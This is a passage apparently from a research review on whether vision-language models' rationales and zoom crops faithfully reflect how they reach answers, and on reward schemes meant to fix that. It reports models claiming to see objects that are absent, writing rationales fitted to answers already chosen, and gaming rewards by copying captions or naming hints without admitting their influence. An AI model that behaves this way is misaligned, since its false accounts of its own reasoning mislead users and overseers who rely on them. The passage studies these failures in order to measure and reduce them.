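The gap is 1 if the model is certain of the correct option and −1 if it is certain of a wrong one. They measure it before the request (g_before), after the request and the real crop (g_real), and after the same request and a random crop (g_random). Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

$$\mathrm{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

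Suppose the gap for "a tennis racket" is 0.20 before the model zooms in. It rises to 0.75 if the request returns a crop of the man's hand, and to 0.60 if the same request returns a patch of fence. Of the 0.55 increase with the crop of the hand, 0.40 comes from making the request and receiving any crop at all. The VEG is the remaining 0.15. The request is the same in both cases, so its direct effect on the answer cancels out.

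Wang and colleagues averaged over three random crops for each request. The table gives their results on V*. They call an answer saturated, or settled, if the gap exceeds 0.95 before the request.

| Model | Change with real crop | Change with random crop | VEG | Requests made when the answer was settled | VEG of other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 37% | 0.10 |
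| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 21% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 64% | 0.55 |

After zooming in, DeepEyes became much more confident in the correct answer, but an irrelevant crop raised its confidence almost nine-tenths as much. Comparing its confidence only before and after each crop would therefore overstate how much it used what the crop showed. Random crops had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, while its real crops had a large effect whenever the answer was still undecided.

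A model's answer can also depend on a crop that misleads it. In rollouts that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, its VEG averaged −0.20, so the real crops moved it away from the correct answer.

The measure requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be applied to closed models such as OpenAI's o3. It also captures only the immediate effect of a crop on the answer, but a crop might also affect the answer later by changing what the model writes next.

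### Answers that were settled before the crop

Wang and colleagues then sorted every rollout into one of four groups. A rollout is "Calling Without Looking" if the answer was settled before the first crop, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", a crop helped, but the model either kept zooming after the answer was settled or reached the limit. "Calibrated" rollouts used a helpful crop and stopped in time. The table shows the percentage of V* rollouts in each group.

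| Model | No crop requested | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have nearly the same share of rollouts whose crops had no effect, but for different reasons. The per-request figures imply that in about 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 such rollouts, the answer was already settled. The whole image apparently provided enough information, and no crop could have made the model much more confident. The same was true of only about 56 of DeepEyes's 139 rollouts. In the other 83 or so, a crop could have helped but did not.

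An unnecessary crop does not necessarily mean the explanation is false. A person who recognizes a racket at once may still lean in to check. But a transcript is misleading if it presents the crop as the source of an answer the model had settled on beforehand. In about 58 percent of the Calling Without Looking rollouts, the model stated its final answer before requesting the crop, compared with about 28 percent of the Calibrated rollouts.

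The sorting rule is based only on a rollout's most helpful crop, so a rollout whose only crop pushed the model toward a wrong answer counts as Calling Without Looking, even though the crop had an effect. Such cases seem uncommon. About 5 percent of DeepEyes' first crops and 8 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's were clearly harmful.

Wang and colleagues also found that most of the accuracy gain from the tool came from the Calibrated rollouts. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these added 7.6 points and the other groups lost a little, leaving a total gain of 6.9. This is partly true by definition, because a rollout can be Calibrated only if a crop raised the probability of the correct answer. The sizes of the groups are more informative. They stayed reasonably stable when the researchers changed the thresholds, and the pattern was similar on HR-Bench 4K, a set of questions about very large pictures.

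### Does the model describe the crop truthfully?

A crop could influence a model's answer even if the model described the crop falsely. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, including their own FaithTwI, describe crops accurately. They let each model request its first crop on the V* benchmark, then returned either a crop centered on the object in question or a random crop without it. Another model judged whether the next block of reasoning claimed that the object was visible.

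| Model | Claims to see an absent object | Denies a visible object | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the object as visible almost every time, so its descriptions gave no information about what the crop contained. PixelReasoner could sometimes distinguish a random crop from the correct one, but it reported the object as visible in about 95 percent of plain gray or black squares.

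CodeV, which Hou and colleagues trained, made the opposite error. Its training rewarded it for zooming in on the right object, yet it usually wrote that the object was not there. It could then zoom in again and answer correctly. CodeV zoomed in again whether or not the object was in view, so the extra zooming is not evidence of careful checking.

Four people labeled a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them. On the replaced crops, they agreed with the judge 95.6 percent of the time, so errors by the judge are unlikely to explain such large differences.

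DeepEyes gave or clearly implied its final answer before the first crop arrived in 83.7 percent of cases, which may explain its claims. PixelReasoner did this much less often, and CodeV rarely did, so their errors need another explanation.

These tests measure grounding. As Zhao and colleagues note, the scores don't show how the crop affects the final answer.

### How the false claims grew during training

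Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training with the original code and 47,000 questions, testing the model every ten steps. Over 80 steps, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent. The share of random crops in which it claimed to see the object rose from 51.7 to 100 percent, while the share of visible objects it denied seeing fell from 24.6 percent to zero.

The model requested crops throughout training, but it was learning to answer from the whole image. After the last training step, the zoom tool added only 2.2 points on V*, and on HR-Bench 4K the model scored 2 points higher without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training questions were the cause. If a model can answer a question without zooming in, it earns the reward whatever it writes about the crop. As the model improves, it can answer more questions without zooming in.

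### Training on questions that need the crop

Their remedy is to keep choosing questions on which the right crop would help. For each candidate question q about an image I, the current model answers several times from the whole image alone, and several times with the correct crop V⁺ supplied as well. A question enters training only if the crop raises accuracy by at least a threshold δ:

$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

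Suppose the model identifies a small object correctly 30 percent of the time from the whole picture and 80 percent of the time with the correct crop. The difference is 50 points, so the question would probably qualify. If the model later reaches 80 percent from the whole picture, the question no longer qualifies. The correct crop is used only to select questions. During training, the model has to decide whether and where to zoom in.

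Selection requires questions with known evidence, so Zhao and colleagues used an object detector to find objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in large pictures, and another model to write questions about the objects' details. They discarded any question that the question-writing model could answer without the picture. About 23 percent of the questions they checked during training passed the selection test.

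Three other parts of the method also matter:

- **A warm-up.** Before reinforcement learning, the model studied 1,000 examples in which the reasoning first describes each crop and then states whether the object is fully visible, partly visible or missing.
- **Hidden evidence.** For some questions, the researchers obscured the object, and the model had to say that the question could not be answered. In others, they obscured an irrelevant area and the original answer still applied, so an edited picture was not in itself a sign that the question was unanswerable.
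- **A bonus for not zooming.** The model sampled 12 rollouts per question. If at least six were correct and at least three of the correct ones had used no crop, those that used no crop earned extra reward. A model that always zooms in gets little practice at answering directly, which would make the selection test underestimate what it can see unaided.

The resulting model, FaithTwI, described 94.5 percent of the test crops correctly. It scored 90.1 percent on V*, compared with 78.5 percent for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On HR-Bench 8K, which has even larger images, it scored 77.3 percent with the tool and 71.5 percent without it. The tool therefore helped, though this comparison does not show which answers depended on the crops.

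The selection rule accounts for only a small part of the improvement in descriptions. A version trained without selection or the bonus still described 91.9 percent of crops correctly and scored 90.1 percent on V*. Selection and the bonus together helped more on HR-Bench 8K, where the version without them scored 71.9 percent. Without the warm-up, the model described the object as present in 96.3 percent of random crops, almost as often as DeepEyes. The warm-up's examples of truthful description were therefore essential, even when the training questions required a closer look.

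### Rewarding crops of the right region

CodeV and another model, ViRL, reward the crop itself. CodeV's reward adds a score for its crops to the score for its answer:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

The second score is an average over the model's crops. For each crop, a larger vision-language model sees the question and the crop, but not the reasoning, and judges whether the crop clearly shows something needed for the answer. Hou and colleagues chose this design because judging the model's thoughts and code had proved unreliable and expensive. Very large or cluttered crops usually score poorly, so the model can't succeed just by requesting most of the picture. The answer has more weight than this score.

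The design prevents well-written reasoning from swaying the judge, but it also leaves the reasoning unchecked. CodeV can zoom in on the object, write that it doesn't see it, and still get the full crop score, which fits the behavior Zhao and colleagues found.

The reward improved the crops by Hou and colleagues' own measure. CodeV's rollouts included a crop of the right object between 1.3 and 2 times as often as those of the other models that regularly zoomed in. But that measure counts a rollout as successful if any of its crops contains the object. When Zhao and colleagues' annotators looked only at first crops, they found the object in 67.5 percent of CodeV's and 66.3 percent of DeepEyes'. They found it in 90.9 percent of those from FaithTwI, which had no reward for location.

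Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, trained ViRL with reference boxes instead of a judge. If u is the overlap (IoU) between the requested region and the reference, and h is the required minimum, a crop earns

$$r = r_0 \cdot \operatorname{sign}(u - h) + \eta \left\lfloor \frac{\max(0,\, u - h)}{\Delta h} \right\rfloor$$

A crop loses r₀ if its overlap is below the minimum. If its overlap is above the minimum, it gains r₀, plus η for each additional step of Δh. The method also adjusts the advantage that GRPO would otherwise apply equally to a whole rollout. In a successful rollout, a well-placed crop gets more credit and a badly placed one gets less. In an unsuccessful rollout, a badly placed crop gets a larger penalty.

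On V*, ViRL answered 90.4 percent of questions correctly, using about one crop per question, and 87.3 percent of its crops were in the right place. A version with no reward for crop location stopped zooming and still answered 87.6 percent correctly. Since a model can do nearly as well on V* without crops, ViRL's accuracy is weak evidence of whether its answers depend on them.

The ViRL experiments also included a reward for zooming in, which is close to a format reward because it ignores what the crop shows. With this reward, the model made more crops, but their quality did not improve and accuracy often fell. Setting the minimum overlap at 0.5 from the start penalized nearly every early attempt, and the model stopped zooming. With a minimum of 0.2, only 75.5 percent of crops were in the right place. The final version started with a low minimum and raised it during training.

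### Hiding the evidence during training

Hiding the evidence during training gives a model a reason to depend on it, which a reward for location does not. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) used three versions of each picture to train a model that writes bounding boxes. The first version is unmasked. In the second, a mask covers the evidence, and the correct answer becomes "unknown". In the third, masks cover only irrelevant areas and the original answer still applies, so the model can't learn to say "unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

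Let c be 1 if the model gives the original correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let k be 1 if it says "unknown" and 0 otherwise. The answer reward is

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} c - \gamma_1 k & \text{evidence visible} \\ \rho k - \gamma_2 (1-k) - \gamma_3 c & \text{evidence hidden} \end{cases}$$

When the evidence is hidden, the reward penalizes any guess, and it penalizes a correct guess most. If the man's hand were masked, "a tennis racket" would earn the lowest possible score, even if the court and the net made it a reasonable inference. This directly penalizes the shortcut that makes the tennis rationale unfaithful. Separate terms reward the correct format and boxes that overlap the evidence.

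Xu and colleagues tested their model on pictures where people had marked the evidence. When they masked the evidence, their model said "unknown" 64.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.1 percent for GRIT and 33.1 percent for DeepEyes. When they replaced the whole picture with another, the figures were 61.4, 46.3 and 40.3 percent. The comparison favors their model, since only it had learned to say "unknown". It still answered more than a third of the questions after the evidence was gone.

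Xu and colleagues conclude that their model's correct answers depend on the visual evidence, but their results only partly support this. A model might learn to say "unknown" when a mask covers the object named in the question, and otherwise still answer from the background. It would pass the masking test even though its answers to ordinary pictures didn't come from the evidence. A better test would be to change the object instead of hiding it, for instance by turning a racket into an umbrella.

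Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEC*, also hide evidence during training, but they use it to correct individual words instead of scoring whole answers. At each point in a rollout, a slowly updated copy of the model predicts the next token twice, once with the original picture and once with the evidence pixelated. The difference between the two predictions shows which tokens the evidence makes more likely:

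$$d = q(\cdot \mid \text{original picture}) - q(\cdot \mid \text{evidence pixelated})$$

Training then moves the model in that direction, but only where the change agrees with the reward for that rollout and with the rewards for other questions. After training, the model receives only the original picture and does not request crops.

Averaged over ten sets of questions, RAVEC was 2.67 points more accurate than ordinary GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.39 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. The choice of region made some difference, since the smaller model's average over eight sets fell from 51.54 to 50.71 percent when the researchers shuffled the evidence boxes between pictures. Because the method acts on the rationale as well as the answer, it could tie a sentence about the man's hand to the pixels that show it. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether the trained model's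 rationales were faithful.

### Are answer-only rewards to blame?

The causal audit suggests that its findings may result from rewarding only the answer, which can't favor a rollout that uses its crop over one that ignores it and doesn't penalize unnecessary crops when the answer is correct. The audit presents this as a hypothesis because it compared finished models that differed in many ways besides their rewards. Testing the hypothesis would require training the same model on the same questions and varying only the reward.

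The DeepEyes rerun adds some support, since false claims became more common during training. But the rerun had no comparison run with a different reward, and the model was already making false claims about half of the random crops when training began.

FaithTwI's results suggest that answer rewards are not enough to cause the problem. The version without selection or the bonus was rewarded only for its answer and format, and it made false claims about 7.4 percent of random crops. It differed from DeepEyes in its questions and warm-up. The version without the warm-up made false claims about 96.3 percent, even though its questions were carefully selected. At least for truthful descriptions, what the model learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than whether the reward covers anything besides the answer.

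## Does it help to reward consistency and grounding?

A vision-language model trained with answer and format rewards can become more accurate while more of its rationales contradict its answers. Kancheti and colleagues tracked both over 1,000 steps of GRPO, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned to write rationales with boxes. On about 6,300 questions from seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, accuracy rose from 57.7 to 65.1 percent, and the share of inconsistent rationales rose from 7.4 to 26.1 percent.

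The gain in accuracy is smaller than it looks, because the original Qwen model scored 64.2 percent when it answered directly, without a rationale. The trained model scored about one point higher, and a quarter of its rationales did not support its answers. On MindCube, whose questions require combining several views of a scene, 57.1 percent of its rationales did not support its answers.

Models that included coordinates in their reasoning were still inconsistent. The inconsistency rate was 26.0 percent for TreeVGR, whose reward covers the location of its boxes, and 16.2 percent for ViGoRL, which attaches a point to each reasoning step.

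*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study presented at the ICML conference, found a similar decline. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on spatial and counting questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. Consistency generally fell during training, although it varied a great deal between runs that differed only in their random seed. In one example from the supplementary material, a model's reasoning supported a count of one curtain in a room, but its answer was "two", which was correct.

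Zhao and colleagues also made models begin their reasoning with a false statement, such as that a boat is far from some potted plants when it is next to them. The models that kept the most correct answers were the most inconsistent. They often continued the false argument but still gave the right answer, so their answers to those questions did not depend on the written reasoning. A model can stay both accurate and consistent only if it corrects the error in its text. Closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate and more consistent in these tests. However, such models also do some reasoning that users can't see, so the visible text may be a cleaned-up explanation of an answer they have already reached.

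Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, trained four Qwen models with answer and format rewards and had GPT-5 label about 719,000 outputs from different stages of training. When a rationale and its answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the rationale's conclusion. This suggests that the models reached some answers in a way they did not write down.

### Higher accuracy, less sensitivity to the image

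Training for correct answers can also make a model's answers less dependent on the picture. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, one on medical questions with images and one on text alone. They asked 400 questions about X-rays, scans and microscope slides, first with the right image and then with a randomly chosen one.

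| Model | Accuracy | Answers that changed with the image | Visual claims with an unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% | 60.9% |

The last column covers only responses in which the model described something in the image that the question had not mentioned. When the image-trained model did this, it gave the same answer with an unrelated image 60.9 percent of the time. In one case, the text-trained model was given a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. It wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* warns that clinicians might trust such reasoning to show how the model reached its conclusion.

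An unchanged answer does not always mean that the model ignored the image. If two scans both show a normal liver, the answer should stay the same. Comparing the models is more useful because all three faced the same questions, but the comparison also needs careful interpretation. The accuracy gain is only nine questions. About half of the drop in changed answers came from cases where the untrained model had switched from one wrong answer to another, which may have been erratic guessing. The accuracy lost when the image was swapped fell only from 12.7 to 10.0 points overall, and on one of the four benchmarks it rose from 9 to 17. The training probably reduced reliance on the image, but by less than it appears from the headline figures.

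### How Faithful GRPO works

Kancheti and colleagues' remedy, Faithful GRPO, keeps the answer and format rewards and adds three scores, each with a minimum average that the model should reach.

1. **Consistency.** A judge reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, without the image, and gives 1 if the answer follows from the reasoning and 0 if it does not. Reasoning that misreads the picture still passes if the answer agrees with it.
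2. **Truth of each sentence.** The score is the share of visual claims that a vision-language model judges correct, reading each sentence with the earlier ones as context.
3. **Location of the boxes.** The score measures overlap with the annotated boxes, with penalties for a box that is off-center or the wrong shape. It applies only to questions with annotated boxes.
4. **Thresholds.** Training maximizes the answer and format reward, subject to minimum averages of 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for truth and 0.7 for location.
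5. **Multipliers.** Each score k has a weight λ_k, which starts at 1. After each batch, the weight changes according to how far the batch average c_k is from its threshold τ_k:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - c_k),\ 0,\ 5\big)$$

6. **Separate normalization.** GRPO compares the rollouts for a question on each score separately, then adds up the resulting advantages:

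$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

If only 75 percent of the rationales in a batch are consistent, the weight on consistency grows by 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. A hundred such batches would double the weight from 1 to 2. Once average consistency exceeds 95 percent, the weight starts to fall. The first two scores count only for rollouts with correct answers. Otherwise the model could meet the thresholds with coherent, well-described wrong answers.

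Separate normalization matters because the scores vary by different amounts. Take four rollouts whose answers are worth 1.0 or 0.5 and whose boxes score 0.7 or 0.6, with a weight of 1 on the boxes:

| Rollout | Task reward | Box score | Advantage, scores summed first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, better boxes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Right answer, worse boxes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0 |
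| Wrong answer, better boxes | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, worse boxes | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.18 | −2 |

The small difference between the boxes has little influence if the scores are summed before they are normalized, but it counts as much as getting the answer right if each score is normalized separately. That can be too much when the difference is trivial, which is one reason the weights matter.

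A score that is identical for every rollout has an advantage of zero with or without separate normalization, although Kancheti and colleagues also argue that separate normalization rescues such a score. They call the thresholds hard constraints, but the rule only increases the pressure on the model to meet them, up to a limit of 5, and cannot guarantee that it does.

### What the constraints achieved

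The method nearly eliminated contradictions between the rationale and the answer. Inconsistency fell to 1.7 percent, and the share of correct visual claims rose from 72.7 to 86.0 percent. Accuracy was 67.2 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the same training without the extra scores. (The paper's abstract gives the baseline inconsistency as 24.5 percent, while its text and tables give 26.1.)

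The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, show how much depends on the way the scores are combined.

| Training | Accuracy | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and location added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and location multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate normalization, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
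| Separate normalization, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Simple addition removed most of the inconsistency with almost no loss of accuracy. Separate normalization with fixed weights did better on both measures, and the changing multipliers added less than a point of accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the added and multiplied versions left out the score for true sentences.

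Multiplying the correctness and consistency rewards gives a correct but inconsistent answer no credit, the same as a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues also tried giving credit only for answers that were both correct and consistent, and found that this kept rationales and answers in agreement. Kancheti and colleagues' multiplied reward also tied the format score to the boxes, which may help explain why it did worse.

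Accuracy improved unevenly. More than half of the average gain came from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 41.7 to 49.3 percent. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the seven benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by about one point.

The evaluation is stronger because it used GPT-5.4 for the final scores and a Qwen model for the rewards during training, so the improvement does not just reflect traits that one judge scores highly. But the only judge that Kancheti and colleagues report checking is a third model, which marks the answers. That check does not show how often people would agree with the verdicts on consistency and grounding.

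### Smaller judges and written criteria

CORA uses a judge that needs less compute. Cao and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, on about 72,000 labeled examples to estimate the probability that a rationale supports its answer. They use that probability as a reward and normalize it separately from the answer and format rewards. On new examples, the classifier was right 97 percent of the time for visual puzzles but only 81 percent for math.

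With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inconsistency fell on all five benchmarks, for example from 16.3 to 3.4 percent on a set of visual puzzles. Accuracy rose on all five, by 0.5 to 4 points. When Cao and colleagues summed the rewards before normalizing them, inconsistency fell below 1.3 percent on three benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than CORA's on all five.

Smaller models gave mixed results. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 51.1 to 63.4 percent, but its inconsistency rate barely changed, from 100 to 99.9 percent. Its reasoning still almost never supported its answers, so higher accuracy after such training is not evidence that better reasoning produced it.

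Consistency can also increase mostly among wrong answers. On MathVision, a set of difficult math problems with pictures, the share of outputs that were consistent and correct rose from 9.1 to 15.5 percent, while the share that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2 to 53.8 percent. A consistent wrong answer is still somewhat useful, because a reader can look for the mistake in the reasoning.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces a few general scores with criteria written for each question. Gemini 3 Pro wrote roughly seven criteria for each of 50,248 examples, covering what the image shows, whether the conclusions follow and whether the response complies with the instructions. During training, another model checks each criterion separately. If it can identify the sentence that decided its verdict, the credit or blame for that criterion applies only to the text up to that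 point, so a correct observation need not lose credit for a later mistake.

The checking model compares the response with a written criterion without access to the image, so any error Gemini made in describing the image becomes part of the reward. Compared with answer rewards, the criteria raised average accuracy from 66.3 to 68.0 percent on four tests of general ability and academic knowledge, and from 61.9 to 62.5 percent on seven tests of math, charts and logic. Tian and colleagues call the first group of criteria "visual faithfulness", but those criteria concern grounding. The published results measure accuracy, not whether the answers depended on the stated evidence.

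A reward for consistency can also interact badly with other training. Zhao and colleagues added true and false captions to some of their training questions, hoping that the model would learn to check captions against the image. This made the model more robust to false captions when there was no consistency reward, but with one, training became unstable and the model learned to copy the captions. Copying was an easy way to earn the full reward whenever the caption was true. In one test, a false caption described celery sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The model repeated that statement as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks", although the picture showed carrots. The rationale is consistent with the answer, and may even describe what led to it, but it is false.

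### When better-grounded rationales matter less to the decision

In a study of whether pictures are persuasive, Lee and colleagues measured grounding and consistency and also ran a test that changes the image. They compared three versions of each of four small models: untrained, trained with a reward for correct answers, and trained to imitate rationales from larger models. On average, 61.5 percent of the untrained models' rationales were grounded, compared with 67.6 percent after training with answer rewards and 79.3 percent after training on rationales. The models trained on rationales were also the most consistent.

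For the third measure, GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence cited in it, which an image editor then followed. For example, if the rationale was that a picture was persuasive because of its coffee machine, the editor might make the machine less prominent. The rationale passed if the model then became less confident in its original decision. On this measure, the untrained models scored highest on average.

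A developer who saw only the first two measures would miss this split and conclude that the rationales had improved in every respect. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger models' rationales mention a wide range of visual details, including minor ones. A model that learns to imitate them may accurately describe the coffee machine, the lighting and the tidy counter, although only the coffee machine affects its decision. The added details can improve the description while making it harder to tell what the decision depended on.

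The untrained models could score high on the third measure even when they reasoned poorly. Lee and colleagues found that they often followed a crude rule, treating a picture as persuasive simply because it contained something related to the message. If a model calls a picture persuasive because of a coffee machine and says so, weakening the machine should lower the model's confidence. The explanation would then be fairly faithful, even though the reasoning it describes is poor.

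The size of the trade-off is uncertain. The answer rewards produced better grounding than the rationales did for one of the four models, and another model accounted for much of the loss in sensitivity. Annotators judged that about three-quarters of the edits had the intended effect, and edits can also change other parts of the picture. The grounding judge agreed only moderately with people, mostly because it was stricter.

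It is also unclear why the answer reward improved grounding. Lee and colleagues suggest that it reinforced rationales that led to correct decisions. But in this version they applied the training updates only to the answer, so any change in the rationales must have been a side effect.

### What a judge can certify

The scores used in "Faithful GRPO" measure less than the name suggests. A judge that reads the text can check whether a rationale agrees with the answer, and one that also sees the image can check whether the rationale's claims are true. Neither check shows whether the model used those claims to reach its answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and define "faithfulness" as agreement between the reasoning and the answer, not as an accurate account of how the model decides.

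Both properties are still worth having. Eliminating contradictions between the rationale and the answer removes one definite kind of unfaithfulness. Grounded claims help readers check an answer even if the model reached it in another way. For example, a radiologist who reads that a fracture runs through the left wrist can look at the wrist, and finding the fracture there supports the diagnosis.

That kind of checking works only for the case at hand. The radiologist can't learn from it whether the model will find the next fracture, or whether it relied on the typeface of the hospital's label. To learn either, the radiologist needs an explanation that reflects what the model used.

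### Rationales fitted to the answer

A model can become more consistent by letting its reasoning determine its answer, or by favoring an answer from the start and writing reasoning that leads to it. Suppose a model's reasoning supports "lamp" but it correctly answers "box". Changing the answer to "lamp" would lose the answer reward, while changing the reasoning to support "box" would keep that reward and gain the one for consistency. Cao and colleagues found that inconsistent models' answers are right more often than their reasoning, so the combined rewards will often favor changing the reasoning.

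The new argument may be a real improvement, with the model learning to reach "box" by reasoning, but the reward would be the same if the model had chosen "box" before writing anything and learned to justify it. Training on examples can also teach a model to justify an answer chosen in advance. In Lee and colleagues' study, the larger models had the correct decision available when they wrote their rationales, so the smaller models learned from justifications of answers already given.

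A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer is also one of the few signs of unfaithfulness that a reader can notice without running the model again. A consistency reward removes that sign even if the answer still doesn't come from the reasoning. To test whether this training makes answers depend more on the reasoning, researchers could cut off or alter the reasoning in the model before and after training, and compare how much its answers change. Kancheti, Cao and their colleagues measured how often the reasoning and the answer agreed, but they did not run that test.

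## Can faithfulness itself be rewarded?

A reward can favor faithful rationales if computing it involves an intervention. If the scorer blacks out the man's hand in the tennis photograph and repeats the question, a model that relied on the hand may change its answer, while one that relied on the court will not. The scorer can then reward the first model for a rationale that names the hand without rewarding the second for the same rationale.

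### Rewarding mentions of what changed the answer

In the reward that Cheah and colleagues built from the word-insertion test, I is 1 if the insertion changes the decision, M is 1 if the rationale mentions it, and each is otherwise 0:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I \end{cases}$$

In the story of Jordan, a rationale gets a reward of 1 if it links "secretly" to a selfish motive and 0 if it only repeats how generous Jordan was. If the added word had not changed the answer, these rewards would be reversed.

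The model first answers the question, then receives the question and its answer in a new context and writes 16 rationales, which GRPO compares. Because the rationale comes after the answer, the reward can improve only explanatory faithfulness. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would be right only half the time.

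Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B separately on two kinds of insertion. The first was a random adverb or adjective, such as "smilingly". The second was someone's opinion, always in favor of a wrong option, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The training questions came from e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. The unseen tasks were ComVE and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts. The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention.

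| Model and training insertions | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Unseen tasks, after | Other kind of insertion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.038, 0.057 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 | 0.048, 0.178 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.058, 0.069 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 | 0.210, 0.208 |

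The gains on familiar tasks are large. On unseen tasks, only training on opinions helped much, and it helped Qwen far more than Llama.

Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. The only visible gain was on random words, where Llama's score rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. The paper's text reverses the direction, describing transfer from random words to opinions, and suggests that the model had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. The results table doesn't support that reading, because Llama scored only 0.057 on opinions after training on random words.

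Opinions may have worked better than random adverbs because they allow a simple shortcut that adverbs don't. The stated opinion always favored a wrong option, so an answer that agreed with it had probably changed because of it. A model could therefore get most of the reward by mentioning the opinion whenever its answer matched, without using any information about how it had reached that answer.

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the correct answers rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from about zero to 0.59 for opinions. (The paper's text and table disagree about Llama's figures.) But when these models explained their answers, they still left out the influences they had learned to predict, and often stated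 that the word had made no difference.

### What the trained rationales say

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model could game the reward. A model might copy large parts of the question to be sure of mentioning the insertion, but they found no significant increase in copying in the rationales that correctly mentioned an influential insertion. A model might also write less, to avoid mentioning an insertion that had no effect. This happened to some extent, as rationales became shorter, especially those that did not mention the insertion. Shorter rationales may be more precise, but they also give the reader less information.

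Neither check shows whether a mention of a hint tells the reader how the hint affected the answer. In one example, Qwen had to say whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It answered "no" on its own and "maybe" after reading that a colleague favored "maybe" (option C). The trained model argued that the text did not settle the matter, then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward because the program checks only for a mention of the colleague. But a reader would conclude that the model had worked out the answer independently and then agreed with the colleague.

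The labels may also have become outdated. Cheah and colleagues determined before training which insertions affected the model's decisions. If training changed those decisions, an insertion labeled as influential might no longer have had any effect. They acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions shifting toward the old labels, and they did not measure the size of that shift.

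### Rewarding reasoning that lets others predict the model

A reward can also test whether the rationale helps an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use another language model as the observer, or simulator. Their method applies to reasoning written before the answer:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
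2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue.
3. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
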